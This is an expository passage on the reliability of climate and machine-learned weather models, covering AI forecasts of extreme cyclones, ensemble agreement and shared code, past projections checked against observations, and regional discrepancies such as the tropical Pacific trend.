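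Sun, Hassanzadeh and colleagues (2025), in *Can AI weather models predict out-of-distribution gray swan tropical cyclones?*, tested whether an AI weather model could forecast a storm stronger than any in its training data. They trained a model called FourCastNet on data from 1979 to 2015, leaving out every moment when sea-level pressure anywhere in the tropics fell below 988 hectopascals. This removed a quarter of the data, including roughly all hurricanes and typhoons of Categories 3 to 5, because stronger storms have lower pressure at their centres. As a control, they trained another version after removing the same amount of data at random from moments without such storms. They also trained one version on all the data and two that each lacked strong storms in only one ocean. They trained five copies of each version, for a total of 25 models.

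The test used 20 Category 5 storms from 2018 to 2023, whose central pressure fell below 970 hectopascals. For every storm, the researchers ran each copy from 51 slightly different starting states, giving 5,100 forecasts for each training set. The versions trained on strong storms forecast the strengthening fairly well, though they made the storms somewhat too weak. In forecasts from the version trained without strong storms, pressure barely fell below 980 hectopascals. When a storm was already stronger than any in its training data at the start of the forecast, this version predicted that the storm would weaken.

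This error is especially dangerous for people in a hurricane's path, because the forecast shows a moderate storm with no sign that it is wrong. The usual scores did not reveal the problem either, since all three versions forecast global weather and weak hurricanes about equally well. The control showed that losing a quarter of the data did little harm by itself.

The training data for the version without strong hurricanes included equally low pressures in winter storms outside the tropics, but these form by a different process and did not help it. Versions trained without strong storms from only one ocean did much better on storms in that ocean, evidently because they had learned from similar storms elsewhere. For 3 of 13 storms in the western Pacific, the version trained without that ocean's strong storms did about as well as the version trained on everything. Performance depended on whether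 the training data contained events with similar physics, even if they happened in another place.

Sun and colleagues tested one fairly old model and one kind of extreme weather. *Can AI Forecast the Extremes?* (Chalumeau, Renard and colleagues, 2026) compared three newer models with the European weather centre's physics-based ensemble. For about 90% of the 41 storms scored from 2025, one of the three, FGN, gave the storm's actual positions a higher probability than the ensemble did. But FGN underestimated peak winds, and the ensemble's error was much smaller. A storm's path depends mainly on large-scale winds that are not rare, so a model can predict it without having learned much about extreme strength. Chalumeau and colleagues also did not withhold strong storms from training, so their results do not show whether the newer models can extrapolate.

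### From weather to climate trends

Some machine-learned models can simulate decades of climate, and researchers have begun to compare their results with observed climate change. Rucker, Baxter and colleagues (2025) tested two such models in *Benchmarking Regional Thermodynamic Trends in an AI Emulator, ACE2*. ACE2 learns everything from data, while NeuralGCM solves equations for large-scale air movement and uses a neural network for smaller processes such as clouds. The researchers gave both models the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, ran each 37 times, and compared regional trends from 1981 to 2014 with ERA5 and with dozens of physics-based models. They counted a trend as captured if the observed value lay between the 5th and 95th percentiles of the runs.

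ACE2 and NeuralGCM both captured the extra warming of the Arctic. They also captured the warming high above the tropics, which the physics-based models exaggerated. Both underestimated the increase in extreme heat in the south-western United States, and neither captured the drying there. ACE2 captured the drying in southern South America, which NeuralGCM and the physics-based models missed. Overall, ACE2, which is fully learned, did about as well as the hybrid NeuralGCM and sometimes better.

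Most of this tested the models on familiar conditions, as Rucker and colleagues acknowledge. NeuralGCM had trained on all 34 years. ACE2 had trained on 19 of them, and its developers had used another five to choose the best version, which left only 2001 to 2010 unseen. Both models had trained only on how the weather changes over hours or days, not on the trends themselves, so their success is still some evidence in their favour. *AI Climate Emulators Reproduce Their Parents' Temperature Extremes but Lose Land Memory* (2026) used only the ten unseen years to check ACE2's hot days. It found that ACE2 reproduced temperature extremes but lost land memory, the process through which conditions such as dry soil can keep later weeks hot.

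Another comparison raised doubts about whether ACE2 reproduces warming for the right reasons. An international project gave several machine-learned models the observed sea temperatures and sea ice, but not carbon dioxide levels. *Variable Masking for Climate Emulation in ACE* (2026) reports that a version of ACE2 failed to reproduce the warming of the air properly under these conditions. Versions that do receive carbon dioxide seem to rely on its steady rise more than on sea temperature. This shortcut worked in the training years because the two rose together, but it could fail in a future where carbon dioxide levels off while the oceans keep warming. NeuralGCM captured most of the warming trend without carbon dioxide. Two fully learned models did too, which suggests that a model doesn't need equations for the movement of air to avoid the shortcut.

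No one has measured weather under tripled carbon dioxide, so researchers test machine-learned models of those conditions against physics-based models. *Artificial intelligence pathways from weather to climate* (2026) describes a version of ACE2 that reproduced how extreme rainfall changes when carbon dioxide triples in a physics-based model with cells about 100 km wide. It was more accurate at this than a version of the physics-based model with cells about 400 km wide. This is good evidence that the learned model can stand in for the slower physics-based model, but it adds no evidence that the physics-based model is right. The original CESM2, for example, made the ice age several degrees too cold, and a learned model that copied it perfectly would have made the same error.

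## Agreement among models

Many climate models from different groups share ideas, formulas and code, though they are not copies of one another in the way that a learned model may be a copy of a physics-based one. How strongly their agreement supports a prediction depends partly on how much they share.

### Two kinds of ensemble

Climate scientists use two kinds of ensemble to study how errors in a model might affect its predictions. A multi-model ensemble contains models with different structures. The largest come from CMIP, whose sixth round had 89 model versions from 35 groups in 2020, according to the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy. A perturbed-parameter ensemble contains many versions of one model, each with different values for uncertain quantities such as the speed of falling ice crystals. The Met Office's fifteen variants of its own model are an example.

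Modellers can plan a perturbed-parameter ensemble to cover the plausible values thoroughly. But every member has the same structure, so a cloud formula with the wrong form will be wrong in all of them. The 3,000 runs of CovidSim had this limitation too.

A multi-model ensemble varies model structure without a plan, because it contains whatever models the modelling groups choose to submit. Scientists therefore call it an "ensemble of opportunity". The groups use the same physical theories and similar computers, so their models may leave out the same processes. A model that nobody has built could give a result outside the ensemble's range.

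### What agreement can support

Scientists call a result robust if all or most of the models in an ensemble produce it. In *What does it mean when climate models agree?*, Pirtle, Meyer and Hamilton (2010) observed that climate modellers often treated robustness as a reason for confidence, although they had not assessed how independent their models were.

*Model robustness as a confirmatory virtue* (Lloyd 2015) defends a version of this reasoning. In 58 runs, fourteen models reproduced the twentieth century's warming of about 0.8°C. The models represented clouds and ocean mixing differently, but all contained what Lloyd calls a causal core, the absorption and emission of heat by greenhouse gases. In 19 runs with natural influences alone, five models also agreed with one another, but they produced too little warming.

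Lloyd therefore also requires that the shared result match observations and that the causal core have support of its own, such as John Tyndall's nineteenth-century laboratory experiments on greenhouse gases. The parts that differ between models need some independent evidence too. If these conditions hold, each model tests the causal core in a different setting, and repeated success makes it more credible that greenhouse gases caused the warming.

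Parker (2011) argues in *When Climate Models Agree* that agreement among today's climate models on an interesting hypothesis about the future does not show that the hypothesis is likely to be true, or that scientists should be much more confident in it. An "interesting" hypothesis is one that scientists want to investigate and do not already consider very likely or very unlikely. Parker adds that high confidence would require an assumption about the models' reliability that is often hard to justify.

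Lloyd and Parker are mostly answering different questions. Lloyd wants to explain warming that has already happened, and points out that a good explanation may predict poorly. For example, exposure to the measles virus explains every case of measles, but many people who are exposed don't fall ill. Similarly, the hypothetical Models A and B agree about past warming, which may support the explanation they share, but they disagree about the future.

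### Shared code and shared errors

Lloyd accepts that models may agree because their makers follow the same conventions. Many models also share code inherited from earlier ones. Kuma, Bender and Jönsson (2022), in *Climate model code genealogy and its relation to climate feedbacks and sensitivity*, traced the ancestry of 167 models, 114 of them from CMIP's third, fifth or sixth round. They focused on the code for the atmosphere, where clouds cause much of the disagreement about future warming, and grouped the models by their oldest ancestor.

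About 70% of the model versions in the sixth round came from the three largest families, up from 52% in the fifth and 50% in the third. Families grow partly because their code is easy to obtain. CESM2 belongs to the largest family, whose code is public, and groups in Norway, Italy, China, Taiwan and South Korea have built models from that code. A fault like CESM2's leftover cap on ice crystals could spread this way to models with different names.

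Models within some families also behave alike. In the sixth round, all six models that Kuma and colleagues examined from the Met Office's family had a climate sensitivity above the ensemble average, while all five from a family descended from a Californian model were below it. Models within the two largest families varied widely, so models with a common ancestor do not always give similar results.

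Shared code can shift the average of an ensemble. Average climate sensitivity rose by 0.47°C between the fifth and sixth rounds. When Kuma and colleagues gave related models less weight, the rise shrank to 0.06°C, which suggests that much of it came from a change in the mix of model families. But the same weighting widened the gap between the two rounds in the forcing from doubled carbon dioxide, so the mix of families does not explain all the differences between them.

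Models that share no code can still make the same mistake. Many of them, for example, simulate a false second band of tropical rain in the Pacific. But two models may also give similar results because both are nearly right, so similarity alone does not prove that they share an error.

Agreement between older and newer models can help to rule out particular mistakes as the source of a result. A new generation of models usually has some finer grids, additional processes and corrected programming errors. Parker argues that if its projections resemble the old ones, the faults that modellers fixed probably did not matter much to the earlier result. The agreement does not show whether faults that remain in both generations matter.

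### How much averaging helps

Suppose that N models predict the same quantity. Their errors are centred on zero with standard deviation s, a measure of their typical size, and any two errors have correlation r. If r is 0, the errors are unrelated, and if r is 1, they are identical. The variance of the average error comes from the N separate variances and the N(N − 1) terms that link one model to another:

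(N × s² + N × (N − 1) × r × s²) / N² = s² × (r + (1 − r)/N)

The square root gives the typical error of the models' mean:

error of the mean = s × √(r + (1 − r)/N)

| Number of models | r = 0 | r = 0.1 | r = 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.45s | 0.53s | 0.77s |
| 30 | 0.18s | 0.36s | 0.72s |
| 100 | 0.10s | 0.33s | 0.71s |

Averaging models cancels only the part of the error that they do not share. Averaging 30 models removes more than four fifths of the typical error if their errors are unrelated, but little more than a quarter if the errors have a correlation of 0.5. In the second case, adding another 70 models makes almost no difference.

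The spread of the models' results can hide this problem, because a shared error moves all of them in the same direction. With r = 0.5, the standard deviation of the results would be about 0.71s. Someone who assumed the models were independent would divide this by √30 and report an error of 0.13s for the mean. The true error, 0.72s, is more than five times as large.

Christopher Pennell and Thomas Reichler estimated in 2011, from similarities in the models' errors, that 24 models from CMIP's third round were equivalent to only about eight independent ones. The formula above gives that result when the correlation is about 0.09. At that correlation, even an unlimited number of models would be equivalent to fewer than twelve independent ones.

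### Counting models as votes

Corey Dethier replies to Parker that even closely related models can provide strong evidence on a yes-or-no question. *Contrast Classes and Agreement in Climate Modeling* gives an example in which ten models all support a hypothesis, and each is 1.5 times as likely to do so if the hypothesis is true as if it is false. If the models were independent, their agreement would multiply the odds by 1.5¹⁰, or about 58. Dethier divides this by five to allow for shared errors, which leaves a factor of about 12. A hypothesis that began with even odds would then have a probability of about 0.92.

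The result depends on the allowance for shared errors. Six independent models would provide a factor of 12. If ten models counted as only three independent ones, roughly the proportion that Pennell and Reichler found, the factor would be 3.4 and the probability 0.77. The probability still increases, so Dethier has a good case that agreement can provide some support, but how much remains uncertain.

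Dethier accepts that agreement among models does not help scientists choose between overlapping ranges. If every model gives a climate sensitivity between 1.5 and 4.5°C, every model also gives one between 1 and 5°C, so their agreement is no reason to prefer the narrower range. Scientists have to look at where the results fall within the range, and many practical questions require this. A water company planning a reservoir, for example, needs to know whether rainfall will decrease and by how much.

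Parker's later work treats the models as voters. Condorcet's jury theorem shows that adding independent voters makes the majority more likely to be right, provided that each voter is right more than half the time. With eleven independent models, the majority is right 92% of the time if each model is right 70% of the time, but only 25% of the time if each is right 40% of the time. A small shared bias could make models right less than half the time on some questions, such as whether rainfall will change by more than a certain amount when the true change is close to that amount.

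Parker argues that how often models agree can itself be evidence of their reliability. Suppose eleven independent models each predict whether summer rain will increase or decrease at hundreds of places. If each model is right nine times in ten, at least ten of them will agree at about 70% of the places. If each is right only half the time, this will happen at about 1% of them. Frequent agreement among ten or more models would therefore be strong evidence that they are not right only about half the time. But models that were wrong nine times in ten would agree just as often, so scientists would need other reasons to rule that out.

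The method also requires models that are similarly reliable and not too dependent on one another. Parker notes that models at present tend to agree strongly on questions scientists could already answer, such as whether most places will warm if greenhouse gases keep increasing. They agree less often on local rainfall.

### Why the IPCC turned 90% into 66%

In its 2013 report, the IPCC fitted a bell curve to the models' projections of global warming and took the central 90% of the curve. For one moderately high emissions scenario, this gave a range of 1.4 to 3.1°C of warming between 1986–2005 and 2081–2100. The IPCC judged that actual warming had at least a 66% chance of falling in that range, rather than 90%.

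The report lowered the figure because the models were an ensemble of opportunity with shared limitations, so the proportion of models giving a result was not the probability of that result. The report also warned that agreement alone could not establish a likelihood. Scientists would also have to consider how much the models depended on one another, how well they had simulated relevant past changes, and how well people understood the processes involved.

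If the uncertainty follows a bell curve, the adjustment makes the curve about 1.7 times as wide, because the same range now holds only 66% of the probability. A range with a 90% probability would then run from about 0.8 to 3.7°C.

In the formula for the error of the mean, any two models' errors would have a correlation of 0.5 if the real climate behaved like one more model drawn from the same pool, because both errors are measured against the same reality. The central 90% range from 30 models would then contain the real outcome about 90% of the time. For that to fall to 66%, the correlation would have to be about 0.75. The IPCC's change in effect allowed for the real climate to differ from the models by more than the models typically differ from one another.

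The IPCC reached its 66% figure by judgement, and critics can reasonably ask why it used a bell curve or lowered the probability by one step on its verbal scale instead of two. Philosophers such as Katzav would treat the range only as a set of possible outcomes. Others object that this helps planners too little and understates what scientists know. The IPCC's figure is a compromise between these positions. Scientists have since begun to weight models by performance instead of counting them equally.

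### Probabilities for a square of 25 kilometres

UKCP09, a British set of projections, gave much more local detail. It used a perturbed-parameter ensemble of HadCM3, a Met Office model, to estimate probabilities for squares 25 km wide, including for quantities as specific as the temperature of the warmest summer day and the amount of rain on the wettest winter day. According to the Internet Encyclopedia, UKCP09 gave a probability of 0.5 that summer rainfall in central London would decrease by 20 to 30% by 2080 under a medium emissions scenario.

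Roman Frigg and colleagues urged caution about using such figures. They questioned several of the assumptions behind UKCP09 and argued that errors in model structure could have serious effects at small scales. A one-line equation shows how a small error can ruin a detailed probability. Suppose a quantity x really changes each year by the rule

new x = 3.82 × x × (1 − x)

and a modeller uses 3.83 instead of 3.82. From the same starting value, the two rules never differ by more than 0.0025 in a single step. Yet the modeller's x settles into a cycle of three values, about 0.16, 0.50 and 0.96, so the model gives no chance of a value between 0.6 and 0.9 in the long run. The real x keeps wandering and often falls in that band. Trying many starting values would not reveal the mistake.

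Eric Winsberg and William Goodwin replied that Frigg and colleagues had overstated the limits of these projections. A simple equation can show that small errors sometimes have large effects, but not that they do so in the climate model HadCM3. Climate projections also concern averages and frequencies over decades, which may be predictable even when the order of events is not. Scientists generally agree that predictions are more trustworthy for longer periods, larger areas and better-understood processes. Projections of global warming therefore deserve more confidence than projections of rainfall over a 25 km square. Models have already missed some observed regional trends.

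The dispute is therefore about how large the structural errors are for a particular quantity. In the Met Office's later comparison for British summer rain, its own variants and the models from elsewhere differed by about 30 percentage points on average, which gives some indication of the size. The comparison used a newer model than HadCM3 and covered the whole country, so it does not directly test the London figure. But the gap is three times as wide as the band that UKCP09 gave a probability of 0.5.

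## Climate projections compared with what happened later

Climate scientists have published projections of global temperature since 1970. Unlike the London rainfall figures for 2080, the oldest of these can already be checked against decades of recorded temperatures. No one could have tuned the models behind them to temperatures that came later.

### Seventeen old projections

In 2020 Hausfather, Drake and colleagues published the first systematic check of past climate projections, *Evaluating the Performance of Past Climate Model Projections*. They searched for papers from before the early 1990s that gave both future global temperatures and the carbon dioxide levels they were based on, and found 11 papers containing 14 projections. They added the main projections from the first three IPCC reports, which brought the total to 17, published between 1970 and 2001. The projection in the IPCC's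 2007 report had run for only ten years, so they analysed it separately.

Each of the 17 projections was compared with five temperature records, from the year of publication until 2017 or the end of the projection. A projection counted as consistent with observations if the 95% confidence interval for the difference between the projected and observed trends included zero. Ten were consistent. Four projected too much warming: those by the economist William Nordhaus (1977) and by Stephen Schneider and Starley Thompson (1981), and Scenarios A and B from a 1988 paper by James Hansen and others at NASA. Three projected too little: one by Ichtiaque Rasool and Schneider (1971), one of two that Hansen's group published in 1981, and Scenario C from the 1988 paper.

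A projection can fail because the model responds wrongly to forcing, or because its makers assumed the wrong forcing. Only about nine of the 17 had assumed a forcing within the uncertainty of what later occurred. Hausfather and colleagues therefore also compared the warming per unit of forcing, which they expressed as an implied transient climate response. The transient climate response is the warming reached when carbon dioxide, rising 1% a year, has doubled. Doubling carbon dioxide produces a forcing of about 3.7 watts per square metre, so

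implied transient climate response = 3.7 × (change in temperature / change in forcing)

For example, if the world warms by 0.5°C while the forcing rises by 1 watt per square metre, the result is 1.85°C. The researchers left out volcanic and solar forcing because temperature does not respond fully to a sudden change. By this measure, 14 of the 17 projections were consistent with observations. Temperature responded too strongly to forcing in Scenario C and in a 1970 projection by Murray Mitchell, and too weakly in Rasool and Schneider's projection.

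Scenario B has drawn much criticism, because Hansen's group called it perhaps the most plausible of their three and it overestimated the warming up to 2017 by about 54%. Its forcing grew 27% faster than the real forcing, mainly because the group expected more methane and halocarbons, a family of industrial gases that includes CFCs. Dividing one error by the other gives

1.54 / 1.27 ≈ 1.21

The model therefore warmed about 21% too much for each unit of forcing, which is within the uncertainty of the observations. This figure is the fairer one for judging the model, but anyone who had used Scenario B for planning in 1988 would have expected 54% too much warming.

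Hausfather and colleagues also gave each projection a skill score, which is roughly 1 minus its error as a share of the observed trend. A perfect projection scores 1 and a forecast of no change scores 0. The average score was 0.69 on both measures. The table lists nine of the 17 projections, with a note in brackets where one was inconsistent with observations.

| Projection | Warming over time | Warming per unit of forcing |
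|---|---|---|
| Manabe, 1970 | 0.84 | 0.51 |
| Mitchell, 1970 | 0.91 | 0.41 (too strong) |
| Rasool and Schneider, 1971 | 0.19 (too little) | 0.42 (too weak) |
| Sawyer, 1972 | 0.83 | 0.83 |
| Nordhaus, 1977 | 0.67 (too much) | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario A | 0.38 (too much) | 0.81 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario B | 0.48 (too much) | 0.79 |
| Hansen, 1988, Scenario C | 0.66 (too little) | 0.28 (too strong) |
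| IPCC, 1990 | 0.63 | 0.86 |

The test that 14 of the 17 projections passed was less demanding than it may seem. Syukuro Manabe's projection counted as consistent even though its response was about 50% larger than the observed one, because scientists know the past forcing only roughly. The projections also weren't all from separate models. One model produced all three of the 1988 scenarios, of which two passed and one, Scenario C, failed. That failure probably reflects the method of comparison more than the model. The method divides warming by the change in forcing, but Scenario C held forcing roughly constant after 2000, while the model continued to warm because its simulated ocean was still responding to earlier forcing.

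One known bias makes simulated warming trends appear about 7% too high when compared with temperature records. The simulated trends use air temperature everywhere, while the records use water temperature for the oceans, which has risen a little more slowly.

### The comparison up to 2026

Scenario B seems to match observed warming better now than it did in 2017. RealClimate's *Model-Observation Comparisons*, which climate scientists last updated in January 2026, puts observed warming at 0.23°C per decade since 1984. Scenario A projected 0.35°C, B 0.29°C and C 0.15°C, so B is about 26% too high. This comparison starts four years earlier than the one by Hausfather and colleagues and uses a single temperature record, so recent warmth may not explain the whole improvement.

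Zeke Hausfather's *Comparing climate models with observations* (Skeptical Science, December 2025) extended the check to newer models. On average, models from CMIP's third round, which groups ran in about 2004, match the warming trend since 1970 almost exactly. But their makers already knew the temperatures up to about 2004, so only the last two decades test them as predictions. Over that period the models warmed too slowly. For trends that start after about 2003, the observed warming is above the range of the central 90% of runs. The fifth-round models, from about 2011, also warmed too slowly over the past 18 years. The newest models match recent decades better, although many warm too much over the longer period.

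It is too early to tell whether the older models have a real fault. The world warmed at about 0.4°C per decade over the 15 years to 2025, but that period began with a strong La Niña, a natural cooling of the tropical Pacific, and 2024 had an El Niño, a natural warming of the same region. Hausfather estimates that humans caused about 0.27°C of the warming per decade.

The opposite mismatch appeared after 1998, when warming seemed to pause for about 14 years while the models showed continued warming. According to Simpson and colleagues, the pause was most pronounced in an older temperature record that had poor coverage of the Arctic. Models reproduced the slowdown when researchers set tropical Pacific temperatures to match observations. Much of the models' apparent failure therefore came from the measurements and from natural variation.

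A very strong El Niño has made 2026 hot as well. Trapnell (2026), in *El Niño to push 2026 among hottest years on record*, reports that January to September averaged 1.47°C above the 1850–1900 level. Forecasters disagree about how likely the year is to set a record. In early November, Hausfather (2026), in *State of the climate*, gave it a 67% chance of passing 2024, using the average of six datasets. The European Union's Copernicus service put the chance of tying or passing 2024 at 20%, according to Hürriyet Daily News' *2026 'most likely' to be second-hottest year on record* (2026). One El Niño year is weak evidence about a trend over decades, whether or not it sets a record.

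### What the success of simple models supports

Most of the 1970s projections came from energy-balance models so simple that a person could work through them by hand. Their makers took a path of future carbon dioxide and combined it with a climate sensitivity borrowed from a more detailed model. For example, carbon dioxide rose from about 326 parts per million in 1970 to about 370 in 2000. With a sensitivity of 3°C per doubling, the warming would be

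3 × log₂(370/326) ≈ 0.55°C

The world warmed by about half a degree over those years. This calculation contains no winds, rain or ocean currents, so predicting global temperature equally well does not show that a complex model simulates them correctly.

Some of the simple models also succeeded because their errors cancelled. Five of those from the 1970s responded strongly to forcing, probably because their makers assumed that the atmosphere adjusts at once and left out the heat that the ocean absorbs. If, in the earlier formula for gradual warming, the ocean takes up 0.8 watts per square metre for each degree and the planet loses 1.2 to space, leaving out the ocean raises the calculated warming by two thirds. But these modellers also left out every forcing except carbon dioxide, which made their total forcing too low. In four of the five cases, the two errors roughly offset. Mitchell's projection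 has one of the best scores for warming over time but one of the worst for warming per unit of forcing.

The early projections are still good evidence that carbon dioxide warms the world at roughly the expected rate. When they were published, scientists thought the world had been cooling for several decades, so nobody could have produced them by continuing the recent trend. Natural variation was also unlikely to cause half a degree of warming in 30 years, because it typically changes a century's warming by only about 0.1°C. The projections would therefore probably have failed if carbon dioxide had little effect.

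The later projections were easier to get right. By 1995 the world had been warming for two decades, and extending that trend to 2017 would probably have worked about as well as the IPCC's projection. The skill scores don't reflect this, because they compare every projection with a forecast of no change.

Hausfather and colleagues conclude that climate models capture the processes that control global temperature over decades. The evidence supports this conclusion if "processes" means the broad balance between forcing, heat loss and ocean uptake. It supports the models' details of clouds and winds much more weakly, and it is consistent with a wide range of climate sensitivities.

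### A forecast after a volcanic eruption

Volcanic eruptions allow a quicker test of climate models. Mount Pinatubo in the Philippines erupted in June 1991 and put a haze of sulphate particles into the upper atmosphere, where it spread around the world and reflected sunlight. James Hansen and others ran their climate model with an assumed haze nearly twice as thick as the one from El Chichón, a Mexican volcano that erupted in 1982. In January 1992 they published a forecast that global temperature would fall by about half a degree, reach its lowest point late that year, and return to record highs later in the decade. Global temperature did fall by about half a degree by late 1992, and it set new records in the later 1990s.

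This was a demanding test because Hansen's group stated the size and timing of the cooling before most of it had happened, and predicted a change opposite to the recent trend. But an El Niño was warming the world at the same time, so the exact size of the volcanic cooling is uncertain.

In 2002 Brian Soden and others used the eruption to test one process in a climate model, the water-vapour feedback. Warm air can hold more water vapour than cold air, and water vapour is a greenhouse gas, so it should amplify warming or cooling from other causes. A large part of the projected warming depends on this feedback. Satellites had detected that the upper part of the lower atmosphere dried as the world cooled after the eruption, and the model reproduced the drying. When Soden's group reran the model without the feedback, it produced too little cooling.

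The simple energy-balance models could not have provided this evidence, because they contain no water vapour. But the haze lasted only a few years, giving the deep ocean little time to respond, so a model with the wrong long-term sensitivity could still have cooled by about the right amount. A temporary loss of sunlight also may not change clouds in the same way as a lasting increase in greenhouse gases.

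### Beyond global temperature

Simpson and colleagues reviewed how well climate models reproduce 27 observed changes, including changes in rainfall, winds and sea ice. Most of their comparisons use models that were given the observed forcing, so they test models against past data rather than checking forecasts published in advance. But models from the 1970s and 1980s did predict a few of the changes before they appeared in the records, such as the land warming more than the ocean and the Arctic warming most.

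The review uses four grades:

| Grade | Meaning | Number | Examples |
|---|---|---|---|
| Success | Most models have the right direction and size | 10 | Global temperature, total water vapour, marine heatwaves |
| Partial success | The direction and pattern are right but the size is wrong | 7 | Warming high above the tropics, contrast between wet and dry parts of the tropics |
| Discrepancy | Models and observations disagree | 6 | Tropical Pacific temperatures, humidity in dry regions |
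| Uncertain | Poor records, natural variation or doubts about the cause prevent a firm conclusion | 4 | Winter temperatures in central Eurasia, storms in the Southern Hemisphere |

The belt of strong westerly winds in the Southern Hemisphere moved towards the pole while pollution was destroying the ozone layer, and stopped moving when the ozone began to recover. Climate models reproduce both the movement and the pause. This is one of their more convincing successes, because many wrong models could match a steady trend by chance, but fewer would also show it stopping at the right time.

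A projection that is partly right can be useful for one purpose and not another. Models correctly show that rainfall is becoming more unequal between the wet and dry parts of the tropics, which helps scientists identify the cause. But most models make the change too small, so a planner who relied on the simulated amount would underestimate it. Some simulations may also match observations for the wrong reason. In CMIP's fifth round, only simulations that warmed the whole world too much lost as much Arctic sea ice as observers recorded.

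The disagreement over dry regions is surprising because the physics seems simple. Air can hold about 7% more water vapour for each degree of warming. In the models, moisture near the ground in dry regions rises at close to this rate, but observations show no rise on average. In Eurasia, the winter trend since the 1980s is at the edge of what natural variation could produce in the models, so scientists cannot say whether the models are wrong. Four reconstructions of past weather showed southern storms strengthening much more than in the models, but a later study of eight reconstructions found that the size of the gap varied greatly among them.

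The numbers in the table are not a success rate, because the 27 changes are not a random sample. Simpson and colleagues point out that discrepancies are probably easier to publish than successes, and that scientists who examine enough regions and periods will find some discrepancies by chance.

A mismatch does not always mean that the model is wrong, either. This is the Duhem problem again, and the review lists five possible causes:

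1. The model responds wrongly to the forcing. This is probably the main cause in many cases.
2. The model has the wrong amount of natural variation. If it varies too little, the observed trend can fall outside the simulated range even though the average response is right.
3. Modellers gave it the wrong forcing. Fifth-round models missed a weakening of summer storms in the Northern Hemisphere that sixth-round models reproduce, and the improvement may come from a better estimate of aerosols.
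4. The observations are wrong. Early satellite and balloon records showed little warming of the air above the surface, but improved records show substantial warming.
5. The comparison is unfair. One study found that the coldest days of the year were getting colder across the northern mid-latitudes, contrary to the models. Later researchers traced this to a loss of weather stations in the warmer, southern part of the region. Once they allowed for the missing stations, the coldest days showed slight warming, well within the simulated range.

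### The tropical Pacific

The most prominent discrepancy is in the equatorial Pacific. In most models, rising greenhouse gases warm the eastern side more than the western side, reducing the temperature difference between them. Since 1979 the difference has grown instead, and part of the eastern Pacific has cooled. Simpson and colleagues examined 495 simulations, and only one had a trend as large as the average observed estimate. Only 20 exceeded even the lowest estimate that the measurement uncertainty allows.

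One match in 495 could still be bad luck. Even if the models were perfect, someone who examined 100 unrelated features would have about an 18% chance of finding at least one mismatch this extreme. But researchers have found the same disagreement with several temperature datasets and with different start and end dates, so it doesn't depend on one faulty record or a particular choice of years.

The error affects other predictions, because temperatures in the tropical Pacific influence weather far away. When researchers give models the observed sea temperatures, some other errors shrink, including those in low clouds and southern storms. Several of the discrepancies in the review may therefore share one cause. The Pacific error also makes the models' success with global temperature less convincing. Simulations with more warming in the eastern Pacific tend to have more global warming, but the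 real world has warmed more than expected from the models, given how little that region has warmed. The models may reach the right global figure partly because too much warming in the Pacific offsets too little elsewhere.

Scientists have not settled the cause. One hypothesis is that the mismatch comes from errors in the models' average sea temperatures. Another is that it originates in the Southern Ocean, where observers recorded slight cooling but most models simulate warming. Experiments support both to some extent. A version of CESM2's predecessor with much smaller grid cells (about 25 km in the atmosphere and 10 km in the ocean) produced trends closer to those observed in both oceans when it ran short forecasts from observed conditions. Scientists do not yet know which of the improved processes caused this, or whether other models would improve in the same way.

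### A dispute about the standard approach

In 2025 the climate scientists Tiffany Shaw and Bjorn Stevens argued in *Nature* that such discrepancies may call for a change in how scientists model regional climate. *Regional climate signals pose new challenges for climate science*, from the Max Planck Institute for Meteorology, which Stevens directs, explains their reasoning. For 60 years, climate scientists have applied the laws of physics to large-scale motions and assumed that large-scale averages determine what happens on small scales, an assumption that every cloud parameterisation depends on.

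Shaw and Stevens think the assumption may fail in the tropics, where changes in the large-scale circulation arise from disturbances on small and intermediate scales. Current models lack the mechanisms that connect these scales. If the assumption does fail there, tuning the models further would not solve the problem. They list several surprises besides the Pacific, including a rise in summer blocking over Greenland, in which high pressure stays in place and diverts the weather around it. They compare the situation to physics before quantum theory, when results that did not fit classical physics were accumulating. But they accept that scientists may still explain many of the discrepancies within the standard approach.

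In the talk *Predicting climate change*, Shaw (2026) added that scientists have quantified the uncertainty of regional predictions but never calibrated it with observations. When 90% ranges are well calibrated, about nine in ten contain the real outcome. Shaw also pointed to heatwaves in western Europe, which intensified 3.5 to 4 times as fast as the world warmed between 1979 and 2020, an increase that the models did not capture. Projections of heat and rain in a single country therefore need more caution than their stated ranges suggest.

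Shaw and Stevens do not think the discrepancies weaken the case for cutting emissions. They argue that the response of global temperature to greenhouse gases follows from basic physics, and that scientists predicted it successfully. The early projections support this argument, since even models with no regional detail gave roughly the right warming. But global predictions are not fully separate from regional ones, because the amount of global warming depends on clouds and on the pattern of sea temperatures, both of which the standard approach may represent badly. The discrepancies cast little doubt on whether more greenhouse gas will cause more warming, but they add to the uncertainty about how much.

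In *Understanding regional discrepancies using the climate model hierarchy*, Shaw and Kang (2026) propose running models of increasing complexity to find which process causes each error. In *Observed fingerprint of global warming exposes model biases in regional climate attribution*, Aru, Olonscheck and colleagues (2026) tried to separate the effect of forcing from natural variation in the observations. They compared each place's temperature record since 1850 with the average global warming in seven models. They treated the part of the local record that rose in proportion to global warming as the effect of forcing, and the rest as natural variation.

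To test the method, they applied it to 343 simulations in which they already knew the effect of forcing. It recovered the pattern well for trends of several decades but less well for ten-year trends. When they applied it to the real record, they found that the models produce too much forced warming in the eastern tropical Pacific and too little natural variation there. They attribute the observed cooling in such regions mainly to natural variation. If they are right, two of Simpson and colleagues' five causes operate together, because the models both respond wrongly to forcing and have too little natural variation.

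If forcing cools a region for a while and warms it later, the change will not follow the global curve, and the method will count much of it as natural. If the cooling in the eastern Pacific is natural, it should eventually end, and the region could then warm as most models project. If forcing caused it, the cooling could continue, and the models would remain wrong about the regions whose weather depends on the Pacific. Simpson and colleagues warn that forced change may remain difficult to tell from natural variation in cases like this, even over the next few decades.

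## Using observed warming to choose among climate models

Scientists also use the temperature record to decide which models' predictions to trust. Among the models in CMIP's sixth round, the latest completed, the transient climate response (the warming by the time carbon dioxide has doubled) ranges from 1.3 to 3°C. The IPCC's *Climate Change 2021* (2021) notes that some of these models simulated more past warming than is consistent with the record, and others less.

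The usual method is called an emergent constraint. Researchers take each model's past warming trend and its transient climate response, and fit a straight line through all the models:

transient climate response = a + b × past warming trend

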